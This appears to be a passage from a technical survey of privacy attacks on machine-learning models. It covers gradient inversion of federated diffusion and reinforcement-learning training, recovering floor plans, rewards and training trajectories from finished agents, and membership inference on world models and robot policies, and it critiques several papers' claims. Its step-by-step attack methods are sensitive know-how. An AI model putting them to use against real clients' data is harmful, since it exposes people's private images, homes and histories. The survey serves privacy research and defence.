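*Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) begins with an easier case, in which the server chooses the noise and the time step and sends them to the client. The attacker saves the client's gradient, waits for training to end and uses the finished model as an image generator. The first stage of the attack adjusts the generator's input until the generated picture produces a gradient close to the saved one. The second stage adjusts the pixels directly.

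The table compares this with ordinary gradient matching, as in the 2019 attack by Zhu, Liu and Han, on images of 128 by 128 pixels. Its PSNR figures are about 48 decibels lower than the paper's, to correct for a formula that assumes pixel values up to 255 when the errors appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1. A lower LPIPS means a closer match.

| Private images | Attack | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
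| Faces (CelebA) | Gradient matching | 18.0 dB | 0.67 |
| Faces (CelebA) | First stage only | 22.2 dB | 0.11 |
| Faces (CelebA) | Both stages | 31.4 dB | 0.04 |
| Bedrooms (LSUN) | Gradient matching | 17.2 dB | 0.64 |
| Bedrooms (LSUN) | First stage only | 18.6 dB | 0.26 |
| Bedrooms (LSUN) | Both stages | 41.5 dB | 0.003 |

After the first stage, the faces looked realistic but differed from the originals in hair, face shape and background. The second stage corrected these details.

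If the client keeps the noise and the time step t private, the attacker searches for them alongside the image. Because t is a whole number, the attacker keeps a score for each possible value, adjusts the scores gradually and uses the value with the highest score. The attacker starts with a random guess for the noise, changes it slowly and leaves it fixed in every other block of 50 iterations, which gives the searches for the image and t a stable target.

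In 2024, this worked only on images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the copies were not very close, with an LPIPS of 0.14, above the 0.1 that Du and colleagues treat as the limit for a recognisable image. The published version, *GIDM* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), combined the three searches with the two-stage method and reported nearly identical copies at 128 by 128 pixels. The search for the time step t was essential, since using a random one gave something close to random pixels. With the right kind of search for t but random noise, the result was clearly a face but lacked the details of the original.

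That last result suggests that the finished model makes the reconstructed face plausible, while the client's gradient makes it resemble the person in the client's image. But the test conditions favoured the attack, since each gradient came from a single image and a single training step.

### Is generative training easier to invert?

None of these studies trained the same network on the same data as both a classifier and a generator, so we can only compare the two indirectly. For text, the training task seems to matter less than the network's design. TIGER recovered text from next-token prediction, and SOMP and TIGER's encoder attack worked with classification. These attacks all exploit the attention layers and the finite vocabulary, which a language model has whatever its task.

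Decoders seem easier to attack than encoders. Feng and colleagues argue that they are, because a decoder's next-token predictions can guide the search. TIGER's results also support this, but its decoder had 4 billion weights and its encoder 300 million, so the difference in size may explain some of the gap.

LAMP, an older method, also fails with next-token prediction because it assumes that the attacker knows the labels, which here are the private text itself, shifted by one token. Kalikman and colleagues tested a label-free version of LAMP on Gemma, and it recovered nothing, even from a single text.

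Diffusion training looks harder to invert than classifier training. Gradient matching alone recovered little more than the colours of a 128-pixel image, even when the attacker knew the noise and the time step. The successful attack also needed the finished model, so the server's operator could not carry it out until training was over. Larger batches should make inversion harder still, because standard diffusion training gives each image its own noise and time step.

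## What does a finished reinforcement-learning agent reveal?

A finished reinforcement-learning policy depends on the environment and rewards that shaped it, even though the agent often keeps no training data. Researchers have therefore attacked agents to infer the layout or physics of the training environment, or the reward function, which assigns a reward to each state. When an agent learned from stored trajectories, they have also tried to identify those trajectories.

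An agent's training environment, rewards and trajectories can all be private. A robot's training environment may be somebody's home, a recommendation system's rewards may be one customer's ratings, and a treatment-planning agent's trajectories may be patients' histories. The attackers in this section have only the finished agent, and not the gradients sent during training, from which Bhujel and colleagues reconstructed robots' observations and actions.

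### Why different environments can produce the same policy

Take an agent in a room of six cells:

| A | B | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| C | D | E |

The agent can move up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 at the goal and is trained to get there as soon as possible. The next table shows its best moves in an empty room and in a room with a wall in cell D.

| Cell | Empty room | Wall in D |
|---|---|---|
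| A | Right | Right |
| B | Right | Right |
| C | Up or right | Up |
| D | Up or right | – |
| E | Up | Up |

In the empty room, the agent can reach the goal from C in three steps by moving either up or right first. If it learns to move up, it and an agent trained with the wall act identically in every cell that both can enter. An attacker could test each agent in D, but the one trained with the wall has never been there, so its action would be arbitrary.

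Action probabilities can help distinguish the two rooms. An agent trained in the empty room might go up from C half the time and right the other half, whereas one trained with the wall would almost always go up. Prior knowledge helps too. An attacker might know that the room has one wall, in either A or D. A wall in A would force the agent to go right from C, so an agent that goes up must have trained with the wall in D.

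### Recovering a floor plan

Pan and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid using a view from above, then removed all the obstacles. The agent still took its old route around where they had been. It had memorised the route instead of learning to navigate, so its actions still contained information about the removed obstacles.

The main test used 20 random floor plans of 7 by 7 cells, with agents trained on each one. The agents saw only distances measured in eight directions, like a laser scanner's readings, and not the plan itself. They could move in four directions or stay put. They earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for staying put or hitting an obstacle.

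The attacker had black-box access to the agent. Pan and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew a good deal about the environment:

- the possible observations and actions, and where the agent might start
- the reward function and the position of the goal
- the outer walls
- the rules of the floor plans, in which all free cells are connected and inner walls are one cell thick

Even with the goal fixed, the other 48 cells can be free or blocked in about 280 trillion ways, although the rules exclude many of these. Pan and colleagues searched them with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of guesses by combining and altering the best ones:

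1. The attacker generates random floor plans that obey the rules.
2. The attacker trains a new agent on each plan and counts the states in which it acts like the target agent.
3. The attacker keeps the best plans and creates new ones by replacing a stretch of one good plan with the same stretch of another. Each cell of a new plan then has a 5% chance of switching between free and blocked.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, runs the whole search from eight random starts, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

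The count in step 2 replaces the class score used to invert a classifier. It takes much more computation, because each guess requires training another agent.

Pan and colleagues attacked two kinds of agent. A DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the long-run reward of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate, so the attacker sees only the chosen action. A policy-gradient agent assigns a probability to every action, and the attacker can compare all the probabilities. The table gives the share of cells that each search classified correctly as free or blocked. The searches took about 4,000 to 5,000 seconds.

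| Search method | DQN agents | Policy-gradient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 61.31% | 68.55% |
| Search by another reinforcement-learning agent | 81.63% | 71.42% |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.55% | 95.83% |

On a plan of 49 cells, the genetic algorithm got about two cells wrong for policy-gradient agents and five for DQN agents. Random search scored well above zero partly because any guess gets some cells right by luck. Pan and colleagues don't report a score for an empty plan, which would be a useful baseline because it gets every free cell right without using the agent.

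As in the six-cell example, many wrong floor plans can reproduce a DQN agent's actions. On one floor plan that Pan and colleagues examined closely, the search found plans that matched the DQN agent's actions better than its plans for the policy-gradient agent matched that agent's actions. But the plans for the DQN agent had only about 70% of their cells right on average, while some searches against the policy-gradient agent averaged over 90%.

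The experiment shows that an agent trained on one small map can reveal most of it to a well-informed attacker. A real building would have far more possible layouts, and the attacker might not know the reward function. Pan and colleagues also expect their attack to fail against an agent that has learned to plan a route wherever it is placed, though they didn't test this.

### Choosing from a list of environments

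In another experiment, Pan and colleagues gave the attacker a list of possible training environments that included the target agent's. The attacker trained several agents in each environment, ran every agent in all the environments, and recorded the average and variance of its rewards in each. With six environments, this gave 12 numbers per agent. The attacker then trained a simple classifier to predict an agent's training environment from these numbers and applied it to the target agent.

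| Simulator | What differed between environments | Choices | Random guessing | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Torso density, joint friction or motor power | 6 | 16.7% | 81.3% |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot | Torso density, joint friction or motor power | 6 | 16.7% | 82.3% |
| Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot | A setting for the speed at which the body tilts | 9 | 11.1% | 88.9% |
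| TORCS, a car-racing game | Friction of the road and its surroundings | 5 | 20.0% | 94.3% |

The classifier was necessary because an agent doesn't always do best in the environment it trained in. In the racing game, an agent trained on a normal road did as well on rough and very rough roads as on the normal one.

These accuracies are far above random guessing, but the attack reveals much less than a floor plan would. Picking one of nine environments gives at most 3.2 bits of information. The attacker must also be able to run the target agent in a simulation of every environment on the list. This is realistic if, for example, a company publishes a control policy and a competitor wants to know which of several commercially available robots it was made for.

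### Recovering the reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Researchers developed it for purposes such as learning a task from expert demonstrations, but an attacker can use it too. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) used it to test whether differential privacy hides an agent's rewards.

This problem has no unique answer either. In the six-cell room, a reward of 10 at the goal leads to the same best moves as a reward of 1. If every reward were zero, all policies would be equally good, so that reward function is consistent with any behaviour. The attack by Prakash and colleagues looks for rewards that make the agent's actions much better than the alternatives, and prefers solutions with small rewards overall. They rescaled the true and recovered rewards before comparing them, so that multiplying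 every reward by 10 wouldn't count as an error.

The attacker knew the policy and the environment, including the probability that each action leads to each next state. The environments were 24 versions of FrozenLake, a game in which the agent tries to cross a slippery grid to a goal without falling into holes. Half the maps were 5 by 5 cells and half were 10 by 10.

Prakash and colleagues tested eight private training algorithms: four versions of DQN, three of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and one of value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's long-run reward. They ran each algorithm with nine settings of the privacy budget epsilon, from 0.1 (the strictest) to infinity (no privacy), and repeated every experiment ten times.

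Prakash and colleagues found that stricter differential privacy budgets did not tend to make the recovered rewards less accurate, on either size of map or by any of four measures of error. Accuracy should have fallen if differential privacy protected the rewards. The training method mattered more, with recovered rewards least accurate for DQN agents and most accurate for value iteration, although most of the agents played the game about equally well.

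The researchers conclude that private training doesn't protect the reward function. However, the error could also have stayed flat across privacy budgets because the attack learned little from any of the agents. For DQN and PPO, the strictest budget required noise with a standard deviation of 94,229, while the training signal it was meant to hide had a size of at most 1. An agent trained with that much noise should retain almost no trace of its rewards. If its rewards were still as easy to recover as those of an agent trained without noise, much of the attack's apparent success may have come from what the attacker already knew about the map. Checking this would require the error of a guess made without the policy, but the researchers compared private agents only with non-private ones.

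The evidence is better for value iteration, because some recovered reward maps clearly resembled the real ones. One showed a barrier along the right side, and another showed the rewarding blocks inside a maze. But the attack also marked a dead end as rewarding, and it did poorly in the middle of a map where the agent kept to the edges.

### Can a useful policy hide its reward?

Anyone with the map and a good policy can find the goal by following the agent's moves. Adding noise can hide the goal's position, but only by making the agent worse at reaching it.

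The definition of differential privacy shows how strong this conflict is. Prakash and colleagues treat two reward functions as neighbours if the distance between them is at most 1. If a goal worth 1 moves from one corner to another, the old and new reward functions are √2 (about 1.41) apart, so they are not neighbours. But a reward function that puts 0.5 in each corner is a neighbour of both, so the guarantee applies twice, once between the old function and this one and once between this one and the new function.

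With an epsilon of 0.1, the probability of any training outcome can change by a factor of at most e^0.1 at each step, ignoring the small extra allowance in their version of the guarantee. If training produces an agent that heads for the old corner 90% of the time when the goal is there, then after the goal moves, it must still produce such an agent with a probability of at least

0.9 / e^(2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.74

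The agent would therefore go to the wrong corner at least 74% of the time. With an epsilon of 10, the limit is loose enough for the agent to reach the new goal reliably, but the guarantee no longer protects the goal's location.

A useful policy doesn't have to reveal every detail of its reward function. It need not show whether the goal is worth 1 or 10, or how bad a hole is if the agent never goes near it. When the reward combines data from thousands of people, one person's contribution can also stay hidden, because removing that person barely changes the best actions. Privacy is harder to protect in an example from Prakash and colleagues, a recommendation system with a separate policy for each user, because good recommendations for one person inevitably reveal something about that person's tastes.

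### Which trajectories did the agent learn from?

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of trajectories instead of exploring. Hospitals might train agents this way because they can't let a half-trained one experiment on patients. An attacker can then try to tell whether a particular trajectory was in the training set, which is called membership inference, but none of the attacks below reconstructs a trajectory the attacker doesn't already have.

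Gomrokchi and colleagues attacked agents trained with batch-constrained Q-learning, a method that keeps an agent's actions close to those in its stored data. Their attacker starts the target agent from the same state as a known trajectory and records its actions. A classifier then compares the two sequences of actions, ignoring the states and rewards. The attacker trains this classifier using their own agents, whose training data they know.

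The agents controlled simulated robots. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The group attack tests 50 trajectories together, as when several come from the same person.

| Robot | Maximum trajectory length | Single trajectory | Group of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 steps | 67% | 72% |
| Hopper | 500 steps | 84% | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 10 steps | 55% | 65% |
| HalfCheetah | 200 steps | 81% | 96% |
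| Ant, a four-legged robot | 10 steps | 62% | 88% |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 200 steps | 79% | 98% |

The paper's headline accuracies of 84% and 97% are therefore close to the best cases. Longer trajectories gave the attacker more to compare and also produced better agents, whose actions followed the training data more predictably. The order of the actions also mattered, since the classifier was less accurate when Gomrokchi and colleagues trained it on shuffled steps, even though the agents had learned from steps in random order.

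An attack can be highly accurate even if the agent hasn't memorised individual trajectories. If the trajectories it didn't learn from came from a different exploring agent, a classifier could succeed by recognising the explorer's style of movement. Du, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ORL-AUDITOR*, ran a stricter test of an existing membership attack on agents. They split each dataset randomly in half, trained agents on one half and used the other as unseen data. The attack was right only 45% to 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The attack's classifier couldn't even learn to separate its own training examples.

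Du and colleagues give two likely reasons for the failure. Two halves of one dataset are so similar that they produce agents that behave alike, and actions alone may be a poor basis for the test. Their own method, ORL-Auditor, is meant for the owner of a dataset who suspects that somebody has trained an agent on it without permission:

1. The owner trains a network to predict the total future reward that follows from any state and action in the dataset.
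2. The owner trains 15 agents on the dataset, each from a different random start.
3. The owner shows the suspect agent the states from one trajectory and uses the network to rate each action it chooses. The owner does the same with the 15 agents.
4. The owner applies a statistical test for outliers. If the suspect's ratings fit among those of the 15 agents, the owner concludes that it learned from the trajectory.

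Du and colleagues report an accuracy above 95% and a false-positive rate below 2.88%. The test did worse in some cases. For one training method on a walking robot, the false-positive rate was about 12% with one distance measure and about 5% with another.

The agents that hadn't used the owner's dataset had all learned from other datasets, each produced by a separately trained explorer. The test therefore shows that an agent learned from a particular dataset, which is what an owner needs to know, but not that it learned from a particular trajectory in that dataset. An agent trained on everything except one patient's history would probably behave so much like agents trained on the full dataset that the test would still flag it as having used that history.

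The method also worked on public HalfCheetah datasets from Google and DeepMind, but these datasets were easy to tell apart. Agents that copied Google's expert data earned about 12,600 points, while those that copied its random data earned about zero.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TrajDeleter*, needed a test for individual trajectories because they wanted to make agents forget some of them. They cut the audit's time by 97.8% by fine-tuning the agent from before the forgetting to produce the comparison agents, instead of training them from scratch. The audit's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect test, was about 0.88.

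One method removes a trajectory by training the agent to expect low rewards in that trajectory's states while preserving its performance elsewhere. By its developers' own audit, it removed 94.8% of the chosen trajectories in about 1.5% of the time that retraining would take. However, an agent that had never seen a trajectory might still do well in its states after learning from similar ones, so unusually poor behaviour there could itself be a sign that somebody had asked for the trajectory to be deleted.

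### World models

Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change. Given some recent video frames and a sequence of actions, it generates the frames that should follow. The agent can then train on these predictions instead of in the real environment.

An attacker who obtains a world model has much less work to do than one who has only a policy. In the floor-plan attack, the attacker had to guess a map, train an agent on it and compare actions, but a world model can simulate the environment directly. It also represents the environment in an easily readable form. Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* studied two models trained on the video games Breakout and Pong and found that a simple linear formula could recover the positions of objects and the score from the models' internal values.

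A world model is also a generative model, so it may have memorised some of its training video. In *Imagined Memorisation*, Ng tested this on four Atari games with DreamerV3 and IRIS, two well-known agents that have world models. In the main test, the attacker gives the model the start of a recorded episode and the actions that followed, has it generate the next 15 to 45 frames, and compares them with the recording. A closer match counts as evidence that the episode was in the training data.

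For IRIS on Ms. Pac-Man, this test reached an AUC of 0.999 and identified 98% of the training episodes with a false-positive rate of 1%. For DreamerV3 on Krull, the AUC was only 0.682. A more common test measures how well the model predicts the recorded sequence without generating images from it. That test identified none of the training episodes for the same IRIS model and did worse than guessing in five of its eight evaluations.

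Ng attributes the disagreement to how the episodes were collected. The training episodes and the unseen ones came from different policies, so they covered different parts of the games. Ng believes this distorted the standard test but not the image comparison, and therefore that the memorisation is mainly in the decoder, which generates the frames.

The same mismatch could explain some of the near-perfect score. Suppose the training episodes came from a skilled player who often reached the later mazes, and the unseen ones came from a beginner who rarely left the first maze. A world model would draw scenes like those in its training data more accurately than others, even if it had memorised no episode. The comparison would then detect the player's skill rather than whether an episode was used in training.

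Results worse than guessing also suggest a mismatch, because a random split would rarely make unseen episodes consistently easier to predict than training ones. A fairer test would set aside some episodes from the same policy before training. Until someone runs this test, the AUC of 0.999 shows that the model makes the two collections easy to tell apart, but not how much of the difference is due to memorisation.

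### Robots that learn from demonstrations

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the bowl", into a movement. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked models fine-tuned on demonstrations of household-style tasks from LIBERO, a set of robotics benchmarks. They trained each model on half of a benchmark's demonstrations, about 190 to 226, and used the other half as unseen data.

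The simplest attack compares the model's movement with the one in the demonstration. A smaller error suggests that the model trained on that step. To test a whole demonstration, the attacker can average these errors, or can ignore the recorded movements and measure only how smooth the model's own sequence of movements is:

smoothness = −(average size of the change from one movement to the next)

A similar score, curvature, measures how abruptly those changes vary. Both scores are based on the idea that a model may move more steadily through a demonstration it was trained on. The table gives the average AUC over four benchmarks for two models, OpenVLA and π0-fast. Every attack also requires the images and the instruction.

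| What the attacker tests | Signal | What else the attacker needs | OpenVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Probability of the recorded movement | The recorded movement and the model's probabilities | 0.809 | 1.000 |
| One step | Error in the movement | The recorded movement | 0.923 | 0.973 |
| Whole demonstration | Average error in the movements | The recorded movements | 1.000 | 0.973 |
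| Whole demonstration | Smoothness | Nothing | 0.999 | 0.608 |
| Whole demonstration | Curvature | Nothing | 0.999 | 0.720 |

An attacker who sees only OpenVLA's movements can identify its training demonstrations almost perfectly. The scores based on smoothness and curvature were much weaker for π0-fast.

This is better evidence of memorisation than the world-model audit because both halves came from the same benchmark. Peng and colleagues also attacked OpenVLA before fine-tuning it, and the AUC was 0.50, so the two halves did not differ in any way that the attack could exploit. The AUC rose to 0.80 after 1,000 training steps and 0.91 after 3,000. The robot's success rate also rose, from 60% after 1,000 steps to about 70% later, so stopping early would reduce the leak but make the robot less useful.

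The result seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' failed attack on randomly split data, but the amount of repetition may explain the difference. Du and colleagues' datasets contained between 500,000 and 2 million steps, while Peng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on a couple of hundred demonstrations for at least 25,000 updates of 128 samples each. On the benchmark with 216 demonstrations, that is an average of nearly 15,000 samples per demonstration, counting repeats. The attacks also used different signals. Peng and colleagues compared the model's movement with the recorded one in exactly the same situation.

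These robots learned through fine-tuning to copy a recorded movement for each image, much as a classifier learns to give the right label, rather than by trial and error. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show that reinforcement learning leaks as much. In Pappu and colleagues' study of code completion, direct fine-tuning led to far more memorisation than reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, because experiments on the much larger datasets used in earlier training would have been too expensive.

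## Does gradient inversion work on reinforcement learning?

When several agents train together by federated learning, the server receives their gradients as well as the shared policy. This gives its operator much more information than someone who attacks a finished agent has. The basic attack is the same as for images, but instead of just an input and a label, an agent's gradient depends on a state, which may combine pictures with other sensor readings, the action the agent chose, and rewards that the server never sees.

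### Household robots

In *Your Room is not Private*, Li, Ding and Zhao (2023) described the first gradient inversion attack on reinforcement learning that they knew of. Their simulated robots look for a better view of an object so that a detector can identify it more confidently. The state consists of a colour picture, a depth picture (which records the distance to each point) and the four coordinates of a box around the object. The robot can choose from seven movements.

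The robot learns with DQN. Training moves the estimated long-run reward of the chosen action, Q̂, towards a target Q, which is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate for the next state. The error is the squared gap between the two. Because the other actions don't enter the error, only one bias in the network's last layer has a non-zero gradient:

∂L/∂bₖ = 2(Q̂ − Q) if k is the chosen action, and 0 otherwise

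Suppose the estimates for three actions are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, the robot takes the second action, and the target is 0.9. The bias gradient is then (0, −0.4, 0). An attacker can see at once that the robot took the second action and that the estimate for that action was too low.

The rest of the attack, called QGI, takes more work. The server's operator is honest-but-curious and knows the weights:

1. The attacker reads the action, and whether the estimate was too high or too low, from the bias gradient.
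2. The attacker searches for the object's coordinates by matching the gradients of the fully connected layers, which the coordinates enter without passing through the image layers.
3. The attacker fixes the coordinates and searches for the two pictures, with a penalty for noisy pixels.
4. The attacker runs the recovered state through the network to get Q̂, estimates the size of the gap from the length of the gradient, and works out the target.

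When Li and colleagues searched for the coordinates first, the recovered box overlapped the real one by more than 90% on average, compared with less than 10% when they searched for everything together.

In tests on 240 samples from 120 simulated rooms, the attack recovered every action correctly. Its errors in the estimated and target values averaged about 1%. A later version of the study adds RGI, an attack on REINFORCE, which trains a policy directly by making actions more likely when high rewards follow. The table gives the average PSNR for images of 150 by 150 pixels.

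| What the robot's cameras record | Recovered picture | QGI (attack on DQN) | RGI (attack on REINFORCE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and depth | Colour | 21.0 dB | 17.1 dB |
| Colour and depth | Depth | 23.2 dB | 18.6 dB |
| Depth only | Depth | 26.5 dB | 37.2 dB |

A PSNR of 21 decibels means a typical error of about 9% of the brightness range. Many rooms were recognisable, and the depth pictures also showed the rooms' size. However, the PSNR for the colour pictures measures only errors in brightness, and Li and colleagues rescaled each recovered picture so that its brightest pixel had the maximum value.

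The conditions also favored the attacker, because each gradient came from a single step and, in the main tests, the network had not yet been trained. Du and colleagues found that image classifiers leak much more at that stage than later. The rule for reading the action works directly only for one or two samples. With more samples, several biases have non-zero gradients, and the attacker must work out which action belongs to which state.

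QGI can't recover the reward, because the target combines it with the estimate for the next state. RGI recovers the return (the total discounted reward from a given step onwards) with an average error below one millionth. These returns could also reveal individual rewards, although Li and colleagues didn't test that. For example, if the returns at two consecutive steps are 2.8 and 2.0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the reward between them is 2.8 − 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.0.

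Li and colleagues also adapted two attacks on classifiers, Zhu, Liu and Han's original gradient matching and the later method that compares only gradient directions. The pictures were so poor that Li and colleagues compared only the coordinates and the values. The average error in the target value was about 90% for gradient matching and 199% for the later method, compared with 0.7% for QGI.

A likely reason, based on the gradient's formula, is that changing the target changes the gradient's length but not its direction, unless the gap between the predicted value and the target changes sign. Comparing only directions therefore gives almost no information about the target. QGI takes the sign from the bias gradient, so its search doesn't need to estimate the target.

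### Different transitions with the same gradient

A 2025 attack is designed to recover the whole transition, including the reward and the next state. In its main experiments, three clients train agents and send the server the gradients of the value function, the network that estimates long-run reward.

Here an attacker faces a problem that better computers can't solve. In standard value learning, the gradient for one transition is

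g = 2(Q̂(s, a) − [r + γV(s′)]) ∇Q̂(s, a)

where s is the state, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next state, V(s′) its estimated value and γ the discount factor. The part in square brackets is the target, which training treats as a fixed number. The reward and the next state affect the gradient only through that number.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 followed by a state worth 0 gives a target of 1, and so does a reward of 0.1 followed by a state worth 1. The two transitions produce identical gradients if the first state and the action are the same. Replacing the next state with any other that has the same estimated value also leaves the gradient unchanged, even if the two states look very different.

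The current state is easier to recover because it also affects ∇Q̂, which has one entry for every weight. But a search can still find the wrong state. In Seaquest, a submarine game, ordinary gradient matching produced an image without the divers in the original. In a car-racing game, another adapted attack produced a sharp image of a different scene.

The 2025 attack narrows the choice by adding three penalties to the gradient distance:

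‖∇L(s, a, r, s′) − g‖² + α‖s − μ‖² + β(excess reward)² + κ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

The numbers α, β and κ set the weights of the penalties:

- The state penalty favours states close to μ, the average state in some data that the attacker already has.
- The reward penalty applies when the guessed reward lies outside the range that the environment allows.
- The dynamics penalty uses f, a model that the attacker has trained to predict the next state from the current state and the action. It favours transitions that agree with this prediction.

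The dynamics penalty makes the recovered transitions more realistic, but most of the recovered next state comes from the attacker's own model and very little from the gradient. Similarly, when a face is recovered from a classifier, its realism comes from the generator. This works well in a predictable game. But if another car brakes unexpectedly, the model may predict an ordinary next frame, and the gradient can't supply the missing detail.

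Attackers need some data to compute the average state and train the model. About 2,000 to 3,000 samples were enough, or roughly 0.3% of a dataset of one million. These samples appear to have come from the training data, so the attacker already had a small part of the data under attack. In two Atari games, Pong and Qbert, a poorer average computed from only 500 samples gave worse results than no state penalty at all.

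With a good average, adding the state penalty to the other two penalties raised the PSNR for Pong from 40.3 to 46.3 decibels and the share of correct actions from 85% to 93%. The attack already recovered the state closely without the state penalty, since the typical error at 40 decibels is 1% of the brightness range.

### What the penalties guarantee

The theorem supporting the attack in the 2025 attack paper proves less than the paper says it does. The paper interprets it as showing that the penalties restrict the search to transitions that both match the gradient and obey the environment's rules.

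The proof compares the best candidate with the real transition. The real transition matches the gradient exactly, but its state usually differs from the average, so it has a state penalty above zero. The attacker's transition model may also be slightly wrong, which adds a dynamics penalty. The best candidate's total score is no higher than the real transition's, so its gradient error can't exceed the real transition's penalties. The proof doesn't limit how far the candidate may be from the real transition.

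The search can return a false state when that state has a lower penalty than the real one. Suppose the state penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the real state has a squared distance of 4 from the average. If the other penalties are zero, the real transition scores 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. A false state with a squared distance of 1 and a gradient error of 0.2 scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the search returns the false state. This problem is worst for unusual states, which are often the most sensitive. For example, a bedroom with medical equipment around the bed has a larger penalty than one that looks like most others.

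The same study includes a supporting result that the recovered reward must lie within the allowed range. This result also fails for this kind of penalty, which discourages rewards outside the range but, unlike a strict limit, doesn't prevent them. For example, suppose the largest allowed reward is 1, the gradient error is (r − 2)², and the penalty is (r − 1)². Their sum is smallest at r = 1.5, which is outside the range.

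The experiments give better support for the attack than the theorem does. For each gradient, the developers started the search from ten random points and measured how far apart the results were:

| Environment | Average distance without penalties | With penalties | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, an Atari game | 0.284 | 0.108 | 62% |
| Seaquest | 0.264 | 0.118 | 55% |
| Ant, a simulated robot | 0.134 | 0.108 | 19% |

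The study describes this as a reduction of more than 60%, which is true only for Breakout. Closer agreement among the results also doesn't show that they are accurate, because the state penalty pulls every search towards the same average and would bring the results closer together even if they were wrong. The improvement in recovered actions is more convincing because the developers checked those against the real data.

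### Several transitions in one gradient

Agents often train on batches of transitions. Tests of the 2025 attack on such batches used gradients from a trained network that estimates action values. The table gives the mean squared error in the recovered states, which are images for Pong and short lists of numbers for the Hopper robot.

| Transitions in the batch | Pong, error | Pong, time | Hopper, error | Hopper, time |
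|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000008 | 44 s | 0.000001 | 17 s |
| 3 | 0.00027 | 253 s | 0.00004 | 18 s |
| 5 | 0.0010 | 292 s | 0.00008 | 30 s |
| 8 | 0.0071 | 362 s | 0.00012 | 62 s |
| 10 | 0.044 | 361 s | 0.00030 | 91 s |

For Pong, gradient inversion often produced unusable noise when batches had more than three transitions. Hopper's states were easier to recover, probably because each contains far fewer unknown numbers.

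In a game such as Pong, where most of the screen is empty, the attack could have a very low average error and still miss the ball, which is the most important object. If a picture has 84 by 84 pixels and the ball covers four of them, leaving out the ball adds at most 0.0006 to the average error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

These limits are much tighter than those for image classifiers. Du and colleagues found that attacks on classifiers worked on batches of up to about 30 small images. The studies used different networks and images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from reinforcement learning.

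### Reading an action from a policy gradient

Many agents learn a policy and a value function together, which is called actor-critic learning. The estimate from the value function, or critic, helps determine the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

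Bhujel and colleagues proved that the server can read the action exactly from such a gradient, as long as certain conditions hold. The last layer of the policy multiplies a list of activations by a set of weights for each action. The attacker adds up the gradients of each action's weights, which gives

sumₖ = A × H × (pₖ − 1) for the chosen action
sumₖ = A × H × pₖ for every other action

where A is the advantage, H is the sum of the activations and pₖ is the probability that the policy gave to action k.

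Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the agent takes the second action, the advantage is 1 and the activations add up to 2. The three sums are

2 × 0.5 = 1.0
2 × (0.3 − 1) = −1.4
2 × 0.2 = 0.4

The action with the smallest sum, −1.4, is the chosen one. If the advantage is −1 instead, all the signs change and the chosen action has the largest sum. With at least three actions, the attacker doesn't need to know the advantage, because the chosen action always has the sum farthest from zero. With only two actions, the sums are equally far from zero, so the attacker must find the sign of the advantage some other way.

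This resembles how an attacker reads a label from a classifier's gradient. However, training a classifier always pushes the correct label's score up, while an agent may learn to avoid the action it took.

The rule requires activations that are never negative and not all zero, which ReLU layers normally provide. The value function must not share the policy's last layer, and the advantage must not be zero. The policy must also give more than one action a nonzero probability, because otherwise every sum is zero.

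Actor-critic training often adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping several actions possible and slightly changes the calculation. The proof gives a condition under which the rule still works. In the example, the condition requires a value below 0.9, and a typical bonus weight of 0.01 gives about 0.009. The bonus would have to be about 100 times stronger before the guarantee failed.

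The result covers A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO. PPO normally limits how far an action's probability can move from its old value, but the probability hasn't moved yet when a client computes a gradient at the weights it has just received, so both methods give the same gradient. The rule doesn't apply directly to continuous actions, such as the exact force in a robot's joint.

### Reconstructing what a robot saw

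The pictures have no such formula. The attack by Bhujel and colleagues, called TRACE, instead trains a network to turn a sequence of gradients into a sequence of pictures and actions:

1. The attacker runs the shared policy in similar environments and records each picture, action and gradient.
2. The attacker trains a network on these records. One part compresses each gradient, and another part, a transformer, combines it with earlier gradients and pictures.
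3. The attacker feeds in a client's gradients in order. The network draws one picture at a time and uses it as context for the next.

The context helps because a robot's surroundings change little between steps. In the experiments, each action moved the robot 25 centimetres forward or turned the robot or its camera by 15 degrees, so a table visible in one picture will usually appear in the next.

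Bhujel and colleagues tested this in the simulator that Li and colleagues used, on robots that navigate to a given point. They trained the attack in 108 rooms and tested it in 12 others, on 100 sequences of eight steps. The table gives the results for agents trained with PPO. Random guessing would identify 20% of the actions.

| Attack | PSNR | LPIPS | Correct actions | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
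| Gradient matching (2019) | 5.5 dB | 1.22 | 16.6% | 31.0 s |
| *Inverting Gradients* | 8.7 dB | 0.77 | 31.5% | 39.3 s |
| *Learning to Invert* | 16.8 dB | 0.67 | 100% | 1.2 ms |
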